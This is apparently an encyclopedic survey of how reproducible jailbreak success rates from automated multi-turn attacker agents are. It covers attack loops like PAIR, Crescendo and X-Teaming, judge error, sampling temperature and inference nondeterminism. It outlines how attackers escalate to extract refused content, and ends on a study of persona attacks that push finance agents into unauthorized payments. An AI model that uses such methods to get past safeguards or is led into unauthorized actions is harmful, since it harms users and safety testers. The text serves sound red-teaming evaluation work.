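# Run-to-run variance and reproducibility of results from LLM attacker agents

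## What an attacker agent measures and what counts as the same result

An attacker agent is a language model, with a program around it, that holds a conversation with another language model and tries to make it produce something it should refuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a *jailbreak* is any way of getting the refused content. Attacker agents automate the search for jailbreaks. Testers measure the other model's robustness by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. They use it to compare models, check whether a safeguard helped, or rank attack methods.

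Running the same test twice often gives two different rates. Whether the difference matters depends on what the rate is meant to measure and what counts as reproducing it.

Suppose a library's help-desk chatbot has instructions never to disclose five made-up code words, one per department. The chatbot is the *target*, and getting it to state one particular word, say "heron", is a *goal*. The *attacker* is a second language model that knows the goal and writes a message to the chatbot. A *judge*, here a simple rule, searches the chatbot's reply for the word and doesn't find it. The attacker then uses the reply to write another message. The chatbot states the word in its reply to the fourth message, and the program stops.

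All of that is one *conversation*, which is an attempt at one goal from a fresh start until it succeeds or reaches the turn limit. A *run* is one pass over all five goals. The *configuration* is everything the tester holds fixed during the run: the models and their versions, the prompts, the sampling settings, the limits on turns and retries, and the judge.

### The attacker loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that unfold over several turns, write this procedure as a loop. Let x be the goal, π the attacker's overall strategy and Hₜ₋₁ the conversation before turn t. Lightly adapted, turn t goes as follows:

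- qₜ ~ G(π, x, Hₜ₋₁, e₁…eₜ₋₁). The attacker draws a message, given its strategy, the goal, the conversation so far and the earlier scores.
- rₜ ~ M(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁). The target draws a reply.
- eₜ = E(rₜ, x). The judge scores the reply against the goal.
- aₜ = C(Hₜ, eₜ). A control rule picks what happens next: continue to the next turn, retry this one, restart from an earlier point, or stop.

The sign ~ means "drawn from", so the same inputs can give a different message next time. Judges that are language models can vary too.

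Well-known attackers implement this loop differently. PAIR (Chao, Robey and colleagues, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, 2023) revises one self-contained message in response to each failure, and the target sees each version without any history. Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, 2024) opens with a general question and escalates by referring back to the target's replies. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among a planner, an attacker, a verifier and a prompt optimizer, and tries many plans for each goal.

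The control rule strongly affects what the final percentage means. PAIR by default runs 30 parallel streams of up to three messages each, and Chao and colleagues count the goal as achieved if any stream succeeds. Rahman and colleagues use ten plans per goal for most targets and count a success if any reply gets the top score. Both papers therefore report the share of goals achieved within many attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the rule by limiting every attacker to ten exchanges with the target and no restarts. X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%.

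*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the in-loop judge, which determines whether the attacker continues, from the final judge, which determines what counts as a success. When one judge does both, any attempt it wrongly marks as a success ends the attack and is also counted in the results. In the library example, the chatbot might mention herons while answering a question about wading birds. That would end the conversation as a "success", and the same rule would then confirm it.

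The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which replies the final judge reads. Feng and colleagues tested GOAT, another automated multi-turn attacker, against the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 159 goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. GOAT succeeded on 5.0% of goals when only the last reply was judged, and on 66.7% when a success at any of the first ten turns counted. The attacker, target, goals and judge model were the same in both cases, and a paper could report either number as "the ASR".

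### The number observed and the quantity it estimates

The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that it is usually the fraction of *goals* achieved, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. Whether a goal counts as achieved depends on the rule used to combine the attempts at it.

Statistics distinguishes an *estimate*, the number someone observed, from an *estimand*, the underlying quantity that the number is evidence about. In a clinical trial, for example, 65% of patients on a new treatment might survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages are facts about the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns other patients, whom nobody has observed. Likewise, "the chatbot revealed two of five code words on Tuesday" is a record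 of one run, while "this attacker gets a code word out of this chatbot about a third of the time" is a claim about a probability, and Tuesday's run is only some evidence for it.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a simple model of that probability. The model was designed for agents that carry out useful tasks, but it also applies to attacker agents. Each task has a fixed, unknown chance of success, which stays the same across repeated attempts even though the outcome can vary. This chance, written pᵢ for goal i, depends on the whole configuration, not just the target. When Chao and colleagues kept the target, the 100 goals and the search budget fixed and changed only the attacker model, PAIR's success rate was 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5.

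What the attempts can establish also depends on which goals the claim covers. Enough conversations will estimate the average success probability for the five code words to any desired precision, but if the claim is about secrets in general, they still leave open how the chatbot would treat a sixth. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues would have testers specify beforehand a definition of success, a distribution of goals and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without all three, the ASR does not estimate a definite quantity.

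*Reliability* concerns scatter: how far the estimate moves when someone repeats the measurement. *Validity* concerns whether the procedure measures the intended thing at all. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is perfectly reliable. Most of the literature on run-to-run variance is about reliability, but Chouldechova and colleagues think validity is the bigger problem in published comparisons, and their treatment of judge error shows why extra runs cannot settle it. Let α be the true success probability. The rate a tester should expect to see is

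expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example two targets both give way half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The expected rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. That happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one target's replies, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other's. More conversations would shrink the scatter around 60% and 46%, and leave the tester more confident of a difference that does not exist.

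The goals can also be flawed. In a large jailbreak comparison, Chu and colleagues used ten "political activities" requests as examples of what OpenAI's usage policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues reread them and found one whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such a list could be entirely repeatable and still be weak evidence about safety.

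### Three success rates

Papers count most of their results in one of three ways. Suppose the tester in the library makes four runs, so each code word gets four fresh conversations.

| Goal | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Successes | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes | yes |
| Word B | yes | no | no | yes | 2 | yes | no |
| Word C | no | yes | no | no | 1 | yes | no |
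| Word D | no | no | no | no | 0 | no | no |
| Word E | no | no | no | no | 0 | no | no |
| **Rate** | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 7 of 20 = 35% | 3 of 5 = 60% | 1 of 5 = 20% |

The *per-conversation success rate*, also called pass@1, ASR@1 or one-shot success, is the probability that one fresh conversation succeeds, averaged over goals. The estimate from the table is 35%. A single run estimates the same quantity less precisely, and here would have given 40% or 20% depending on which run was used.

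*Success within k* is the share of goals for which at least one of k conversations succeeds, here 60% for k = 4. Papers call it pass@k, ASR@N or "Top-1 of K", though Chouldechova and colleagues note that authors also use "Top-1" for other things. *Success in all k* is the share of goals for which all k conversations succeed, here 20%. It is usually called pass^k, a name from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents, for which getting a refund right three times in four is not good enough.

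If goal i has success probability pᵢ and the conversations are independent, the quantities behind the estimates are the averages over goals of

- pᵢ, for the per-conversation rate;
- 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, for success within k;
- pᵢᵏ, for success in all k.

Success within k can only rise as k grows and success in all k can only fall, so neither figure can be interpreted without its k. Chouldechova and colleagues raised ASRs considerably by sampling more replies to unaltered requests. The per-conversation rate does not determine the other two figures. Suppose a second chatbot reveals its five words in 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 out of four conversations per word. Its per-conversation rate is also 35%, but its success within four is 100% and its success in all four is zero. The first chatbot has one weak spot and never revealed two of its words, whereas the second sometimes reveals each of its words.

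A tester with more than k conversations per goal should use them all. The estimators in *τ-bench* do this by averaging over every possible choice of k from the n conversations held. If c of the n succeeded, then for that goal

- success within k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k);
- success in all k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k).

For k = 2, the four conversations for each word in the table form six pairs. For word A, both conversations succeed in every pair. For word B, five pairs contain at least one success, and one of those contains two. For word C, three pairs contain one success and none contains two. Words D and E have no successes. Averaged over the five words, the rate of success within two conversations is 47%, and the rate of success in both is 23%.

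Which rate to report depends on the concern. Someone who can try fifty times needs only one success, so success within k attempts is the natural measure of exposure to a persistent adversary. If the attacker reaches a goal on every attempt, a developer can reproduce the fault and test it again after a fix. The per-conversation rate is the most convenient for comparing measurements because it doesn't depend on k, but it is often estimated badly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run.

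*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a measure that is easy to confuse with success in all k. It counts a jailbreak only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful", but each repetition resubmits an existing message to the target or the judge, and the attacker writes nothing new. The measure therefore shows how durable a jailbreak is once found, whereas success in all k, as defined here, measures whether the attacker can find a jailbreak afresh each time.

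### Three senses of repeating a result

When people say a result "replicates", they may mean that the same team got the same number again, that another team got it with the same materials, or that the conclusion held with a different attacker. A result can replicate in one of these senses but not another.

When the same team reruns an unchanged configuration, the results count as the same if the rates differ by no more than chance would produce. The transcripts need not match. Milletarì and Kundu observe that repeated attempts at one task typically take different paths, and the definition of pᵢ allows this. In the table, run 1 got words A and B and run 2 got A and C, but both scored 40%, so they provide the same evidence about the rate. A team that wants identical transcripts can save the attacker's messages and resend them, but this tests a fixed list of messages, so it no longer measures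 the attacker.

Requiring runs to breach the same goals is stricter than requiring the same overall success rate, and real attacks only partly meet that standard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results from the same attack search run against the same undefended model with three random seeds. The correlation between the lists of goals breached averaged 0.62, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no association. A second grading of one set of results agreed with the first at 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from the attack and not from the grader. A tester therefore needs more repeated runs to identify which goals a model is weak on than to estimate the overall rate.

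For another team, the difficulty is finding out what the first team did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 with official code and eight from the text of the paper alone. The rebuilders matched the original dataset, target, attack settings and success criterion, and the original judge where feasible. Each of these can change the success rate, so a difference between the original and rebuilt results could come from chance, a missing setting or a mistake in either version. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks authors to report which requests they used, the selection and aggregation rules, the evaluator's version and prompts, and the variation across complete runs. Where evidence on the test set and its uncertainty is missing, it recommends treating observed differences as descriptive only, meaning that they describe those runs but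 are not yet evidence about the underlying probabilities.

Two attackers with different ASRs might still agree on which target is safer. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 goals. Crescendo succeeded on 25% of goals against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while X-Teaming succeeded on 33% and 3%. The Crescendo gap is nine goals and might disappear in a second run, so it is not quite certain that the two attackers rank the targets differently. The X-Teaming gap, 52 goals against 5, is hard to attribute to chance. A reader who saw only the X-Teaming figures would infer a huge difference in robustness that the Crescendo results do not show.

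In tests of newer models by Feng and colleagues, two attacks ranked the targets in opposite orders. On the same number of HarmBench goals, X-Teaming never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and succeeded 6.3% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, while Crescendo succeeded 14.5% and 3.8% of the time, respectively. Their own attacker, trained specifically against each target, reached 66.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 38.4% on GPT-6 Astra. X-Teaming's zero therefore reflected the attack's limits at least as much as the target's resistance. Rankings of attacks may be more stable than rankings of targets. Monteuuis and colleagues found that stricter counting lowered every success rate but left the attacks in the same order.

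Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating a procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid comparison, so keeping one attacker forever may not keep results comparable. For example, measuring toxic speech in English and in French takes different instruments for the same concept, and an unchanged benchmark stops measuring what it used to once its contents enter a model's training data. Attackers are open to the same problem. Rahman and colleagues released 30,000 conversations built with X-Teaming as safety training data. A later model trained on them might resist X-Teaming consistently and very well, and a tester with no other attacker could not tell whether the model had become any harder to jailbreak by other means.

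## Where randomness enters and how it grows over a conversation

In the library example, the chatbot revealed word B in two of four conversations, although the configuration was the same in all four. The difference must have come from inside the loop. Four steps of the loop can vary, and if the models use tools, there is a fifth source of variation.

### The steps that can vary

Randomness enters first through the attacker, which may need a strategy, such as a persona or an order of topics, before it writes anything. Crescendo uses a strategy fixed in advance, while X-Teaming has a language model invent new ones for each goal. The attacker then has to word a message, and one strategy allows many wordings. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling repeatedly from a single fixed strategy can rival more elaborate ways of producing variety, which suggests that wording alone makes a good deal of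 difference. Attackers also differ in when they sample. Some plan the whole series of messages before the conversation starts and revise one only when it fails. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the last reply, so they sample again at every turn.

The target then samples its reply, sometimes after sampling reasoning text that the tester never sees. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, and the service returns the reasoning blocks empty by default. Two conversations can therefore diverge in the hidden reasoning, and the saved transcripts will show only that the replies differ.

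A judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis and colleagues imagine ten replies, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, and a judge that calls a borderline reply harmful half the time. The same ten replies could then score anywhere from 70% to 100%.

The control rule usually adds no randomness, since the same score leads to the same action, but it turns small differences into large ones. If the rule restarts the conversation at a score of 2 and continues it at 3, one point of noise in the judge's score determines whether the conversation so far is kept or discarded.

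Tools can add randomness when the target can search the web, run code or read files. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a study of coding agents, lists tool execution and timing among the possible sources of variation. A search engine may return different pages from one run to the next, or a command that finished in one run may time out in another, and the target's next message depends on the result.

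### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every possible next token it computes a score, called a *logit*. The *temperature* T controls how strongly the choice favours the high scores. If token i has logit zᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and one has a logit 1 higher than the other. The higher-scoring token is chosen 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where the program always takes the top-scoring token instead.

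The attacker, the target and the judge each have their own temperature, and these may not affect results equally. Monteuuis and colleagues resubmitted finished jailbreaks to open models on their own GPUs. Moving the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed success rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The judge's temperature mattered more. When they counted only jailbreaks that the judge called harmful ten times out of ten, Crescendo's success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% with the judge at 1. At temperature 0, asking the judge ten times gave the same rate as asking it once. That is a good reason to run the judge at 0, at least on one's own hardware.

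The case for temperature 0 is weaker for the attacker and the target, because temperature changes what these models do as well as how much they vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20% at temperature 0 with the same surrounding program, while another model's rate barely changed. Setting an attacker to temperature 0 to reduce variance may also weaken it, and its success rate there estimates a different quantity from its success rate at a higher temperature.

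Above temperature 0, the program uses random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called the *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, but not necessarily the same text, even on the tester's own machine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, does not reliably repeat its results when the machine handles several requests at once. SGLang is an open *inference engine*, a program that runs a model and handles requests to it. Its developers wrote a replacement function whose random noise depends only on the inputs and the request's own seed.

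A fixed seed repeats a conversation only if the logits also repeat, because the seed fixes only the random draws. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.731 and the program picks it whenever the random number is below that. With a draw of 0.7305, it picks that token. If the logits shift slightly on the next run and the probability falls to 0.730, the same draw leads to a different token.

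### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

Replies can still vary at temperature 0, even though no token is drawn at random. Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234 and stores 1230, and adding another 4 leaves 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, and it stores 1240. Logits are computed from very long sums, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a different order of addition can change which one has the higher logit and is chosen.

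Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives the same bits every time, and running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) therefore argues that a common explanation is mostly wrong, namely that the order of operations varies because the GPU's thousands of parallel threads finish at unpredictable moments.

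The main cause is *batching*. A server processes many users' requests together, and how the GPU code divides up a sum depends partly on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A row of four numbers that arrives alone may be split between two processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other rows arrive with it, one processor handles the whole row and computes a + b + c + d. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user can't see or control.

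Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Besides other users' requests, the way an engine processes a prompt can change the arithmetic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that an engine may read a long prompt in pieces of varying size, and may either cache its earlier work on a prompt or discard and recompute it. Multi-turn attacks look especially exposed to this, because every turn sends the whole growing conversation back to the model. Hardware also matters. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only if the GPU type, software version, number format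 and number of GPUs sharing the model stay the same. A provider can change all of these within a single conversation by routing successive messages to different kinds of machine.

### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Open engines now partly fix this problem with *batch-invariant* GPU code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used this code to generate 1,000 answers about Feynman, and all were identical. vLLM and SGLang, the two engines that most of the published tests use, both have modes based on this idea. In LMSYS's tests on a small Qwen model, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

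The modes work better for some models than for others. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues compared complete sets of logits while varying the batch, the chunking of the prompt, the use of the cache, and whether the engine read a text in one go or generated it token by token. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, they tried two variants of each engine's mode, and all four showed mismatches under every kind of change. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in every comparison on seven models, but it runs on only one GPU. This is a strict test, because a tiny difference in logits often leaves the chosen token unchanged. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the mode a beta feature and lists the models its developers have checked, which include a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3 model. A tester therefore can't assume that a mode works for a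 given model, but can check quickly by sending one prompt alone and then among many others, and comparing the outputs.

Estimates of the cost vary a lot:

- Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 26 seconds normally and 42 in deterministic mode, after some tuning.
- LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang.
- Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode cut the number of tokens produced per second by up to 74%. Their alternative reads each prompt by itself and then pads every batch to one fixed size, so that the ordinary fast code always meets the same shape. It ran 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's mode, but it suits large jobs and wastes most of its work when few requests are active.
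- *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.
- *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a purpose-built deterministic system, puts the added delay at only about 1.8%.

The figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Losing half its capacity is serious for a company serving customers, but a red team that runs its own attacker and judge can probably accept that loss when running a few hundred conversations overnight.

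### What a tester can fix on a hosted model

A tester cannot turn on any of these modes in someone else's data centre. Providers have offered weaker alternatives. OpenAI tells developers that a fixed seed gives "mostly deterministic" output, and it includes in each reply a *system fingerprint*, a code for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings. Microsoft warns in its documentation of the same feature that replies still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and that longer replies generally vary more.

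Providers are removing even these controls. Users on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, point out that the company has deprecated the seed in its older Chat Completions interface and that the newer Responses interface has none. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a user sets, and it gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. For models that ignore the setting, it is no longer meaningful for a methods section to report that the target ran at temperature 0.

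Fallback rules can change which model answers. Anthropic's safety classifiers may decline a request to Claude Opus 5.5, and a developer can have the service retry it on another model. With that option on, Opus 5.5 might answer a borderline attack message in one conversation and a different model might answer it in the next.

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how repeatable outputs were at temperature 0 on two Claude models that accepted this setting. The provider's terms ruled out jailbreak prompts, so they wrote 20 harmless ones, covering facts, mathematics, code, creative writing and reasoning, and sent each ten times. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the results don't show why the models differed. The test was small and used single questions, many with short answers. Attack conversations are longer, so a tester may see less repetition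 than these figures suggest, particularly with Haiku.

### How one difference spreads

Suppose each of an attacker's ten messages has a 0.95 chance of repeating exactly, provided everything before it has repeated. The chance that all ten repeat is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the target's ten replies are equally repeatable, the chance that the full transcript repeats is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At Haiku's rate of 98.5%, the attacker's ten messages would all repeat 86% of the time, and at Sonnet's 58.5%, about once in 200 tries. These last two figures are rough because they treat every message as an average one from Monteuuis and colleagues' list.

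Longer replies vary more for the same reason. If each token has a 0.999 chance of repeating from one run to the next, a 500-token message repeats in full only about 61% of the time.

The condition "provided everything before it has repeated" matters because once two conversations differ, every later message responds to a different history, and nothing makes the conversations converge again. Suppose the attacker asks the library chatbot "Which departments have code words?" in one conversation and "Do departments have code words?" in another. The chatbot answers the first question with a list, and the attacker follows up on the bird collection. It answers the second with just "yes", and the attacker changes the subject.

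*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures where such splits begin. It studies coding agents that repair faults in real software, so the numbers do not carry over directly to attackers, although the mechanism does. Each agent ran ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the paper reports the first token at which pairs of runs on the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at its usual temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at 0. Temperature 0 therefore delayed the first split by a few dozen tokens, in records where that split typically came within the first 1% of the text.

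In one of their cases, a small difference in wording was enough to change the result. Qwen3-32B attempted the same repair to the web framework Django twice at temperature 0. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, after which one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched inside a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

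In attack conversations, differences also spread through the judge's score, which often guides both the attacker's next message and the control rule. Suppose the library chatbot hints that a code word is a wading bird. A good judge would score that 4 out of 5, and the attacker would continue that line of questioning. If the judge gives it a 2, the attacker drops it even though it was working.

An error by a judge inside the attack loop changes the rest of the conversation, including what the final judge later reads, while an error by a judge that only reads finished conversations changes one entry in the results table. Rescoring the saved transcripts with a better judge corrects the count but can't recover the messages that would have followed a correct score. For measurement purposes, the in-loop judge is therefore part of the attacker, and replacing it or changing its temperature can change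 the success probabilities even if every other setting stays the same.

### Why different transcripts can still give a stable rate

All this might suggest that success rates should be chaotic too. They need not be, because pᵢ, the success probability for goal i, already averages over every conversation the configuration could produce. If h is a complete conversation, and s(h) is 1 when the judge counts it as a success and 0 otherwise, then

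pᵢ = Σₕ P(h | goal i, configuration) × s(h)

Each run draws different conversations from the same distribution, so the expected success rate stays the same as long as the configuration does. Many different conversations also end the same way. A chatbot that guards a secret word badly may reveal it after a question about birds, departments, or spelling. When a divergence does change the outcome, it turns some failures into successes and some successes into failures, and these partly cancel over many goals. Consistent with this, the coding agents' overall scores stayed within a few percentage points from run to run, although their transcripts diverged almost at once.

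The averaging works only if the conversations are independent. Suppose an attacker invents one set of plans for word B and reuses it in all four conversations. A lucky or unlucky plan then shifts all four results in the same direction. The results will agree more closely than if the attacker had made new plans for each conversation, and the tester will think the estimate is more precise than it is.

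In the extreme case, a fully deterministic engine with one seed for everything would produce the same conversation on word B four times. The result could only be zero or four successes, not the two that the tester saw. Running everything at temperature 0 has almost the same effect, because only rounding errors can then make the conversations differ. A tester who controls the engine can avoid this problem by giving each conversation its own seed and recording it. This keeps the random draws separate and still lets anyone with the same setup reproduce a particular conversation.

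## How much repeated runs have been found to differ

Few papers rerun an attacker agent from scratch and report every result. In those that do, the success rate differs between runs of the same configuration by anywhere from one or two to 50 percentage points. The number of goals explains much of that range. Rates over several hundred goals usually repeat to within a few points, but with only ten goals, one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points. Outcomes on individual goals change considerably more often than one would expect from the overall rates.

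### Five seeds and ten prompts

Monteuuis and colleagues ran the broadest test of attacks, which covered PAIR, Crescendo, TAP and Best-of-N. TAP extends PAIR's search into a branching tree. Best-of-N has no attacker model and tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request until one works. The targets were five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The researchers ran each attack five times with different seeds.

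For most configurations, the five success rates lay within 20 points of each other. The exception was Best-of-N with the larger judge, where the rates spanned 50 points when a success required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of the 50 points to using only ten prompts. In their appendix, however, they calculate confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 attempts. Ten prompts looks like the right number for the main results. JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, lists only 100 harmful behaviours, and nearly every rate and difference in the results is an even number of percentage points, as expected from 50 attempts (ten prompts with five seeds each). At a success rate of 50%, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 13 points either way for 50 attempts and about 1.4 points for 5,000.

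Testing on ten prompts would also explain most of the spread between seeds. If an attack succeeds on each prompt 90% of the time, the highest and lowest of five ten-prompt runs would typically differ by a little over 20 points by chance alone. With 1,000 prompts, they would differ by about 2. At a 50% success rate, five runs on ten prompts would typically span about 37 points, so even the 50-point spread is not far beyond what chance would produce. The "up to 20 points" therefore applies to ten-prompt tests, and a tester with 200 goals should expect a much smaller spread.

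PAIR and TAP varied less between seeds than Best-of-N did. The paper suggests this might be because they revise their messages after a failure. But PAIR also succeeded on nearly everything under the one-verdict rule, and a success rate near 100% leaves little room for variation.

### Ten verdicts instead of one

The judge's randomness changed the results at least as much as the seed did. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts instead of one to count an attack as successful, with the judge at a medium temperature, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rates under the ten-verdict rule by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo's rate fell the most, from 86% to 32%.

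A slightly inconsistent judge is enough to produce falls this large. If the judge labels a reply harmful with probability h each time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is h¹⁰, which is 35% for h = 0.9. An h of about 0.91 for every reply that had passed at temperature 0 would explain Crescendo's whole fall.

The results show a 54-point fall in the success rate under the ten-verdict rule when the judge's temperature is raised, but the paper's introduction misreports this as an increase of up to 54 points in the single-verdict rate. With a single verdict, the effect could go in either direction. A judge at temperature 0 always gives its likelier verdict, so a reply with h = 0.6 always counts as a success and one with h = 0.4 never does. At temperature 1, they count as successes 60% and 40% of the time. Whether the overall rate rises or falls therefore depends on how many replies have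 h above 0.5 and how many have h below it.

It's also doubtful that the single-verdict rate is "upward-biased", as Monteuuis and colleagues put it. That would be true if only unanimous verdicts were correct, but a reply that the judge calls harmful eight times in ten may well be harmful, and the ten-verdict rule would reject it 89% of the time. The two rules measure different things, and neither shows whether the judge is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of language-model judges against 6,642 human-verified labels, found that their accuracy on attacked models' replies often fell close to that of random guessing. It also found that judges' mistakes account for part of the success rate of many attacks. A judge at temperature 0 would repeat such a mistake in all ten verdicts.

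The repeated verdicts are for finished jailbreaks, not fresh attacks, so these drops measure something different from the spread between seeds, and the two should not be added together.

### Whether to report seeds and target temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a paper comparing attacks need not report the attack seed or the target's temperature, because neither changed the ranking of the attacks. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds to estimate an absolute success rate.

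A stable order over ten prompts seems good enough for roughly ranking attacks that are far apart, but it can't show much about attacks that are close together. Changing the target's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 points, while the gap between PAIR with Mixtral and PAIR with Vicuna in the original PAIR paper was only 10 points. The target's temperature can therefore matter more than the choice of attacker, so a reader comparing numbers from two papers would want to know it. The evidence also comes only from open models with fairly weak safety training, and the paper leaves open whether it applies to commercial models.

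*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an example in which omitting the temperature would badly mislead readers. The paper studies Best-of-N attacks, which make sense only if the N attempts differ, either because the attack varies the prompt or because the target varies its replies. In one part of the study, the attack turned each request into a single fixed string and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the hundred attempts per request differed only through batching. A reader who didn't know the temperature would take the result for the best of a hundred attempts, when it might be close to the best of one. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by N. In its main results, the median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

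The seed and the target's temperature take one line to report, so there is little reason to leave them out.

### Three runs of a conversational attacker

In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reran a multi-turn attacker in full. The attacker, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, follows five phases in a fixed order, with at most 15 turns. It pursued seven goals against each of six targets, for 42 conversations per run. A panel of three language models judged the replies by a lenient standard, which required a single sign of usable harmful content, and a strict one, which required complete, real and operational detail.

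| Run | Lenient successes | Strict successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 42 (100%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| B | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 29 of 42 (69.0%) |
| C | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) |

The lenient rate barely changed because the attacker was already succeeding almost everywhere. The strict rate had more room to vary, and it varied by 12 points across the three runs, about what chance would produce. If each conversation had a 71% chance of strict success, rates over 42 conversations would have a standard deviation of 7.0 points, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 6.3. Shen and colleagues present the attacker as reproducible because it follows explicit rules for moving from phase to phase. Those rules make the attacker easier to study, but its wording and the target's replies can still vary, and the strict rate varied with them.

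One of the paper's findings shows how this can mislead. Shen and colleagues got a strict success rate of 78.6% with the full attacker and 71.4% when they stopped it before its last phase, and they suggest that the last phase produces more usable answers. But 78.6% was the best of three full runs, and they warn that the gap is therefore an upper bound. The average of the three runs was 71.4%, the same as without the last phase. Stopping the attacker earlier, after its third phase, cut lenient success from 97.6% to 35.7%, which is too large a drop for run-to-run variation to plausibly explain.

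### A stability table with very few tasks

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) study attacks in which an attacker model, GPT-5.4, poses as someone such as a relative or colleague and messages an AI agent that handles a user's money and accounts. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized payment or gives away sensitive information. A program determines this from the log of the agent's actions, so judge noise does not affect the success rate.

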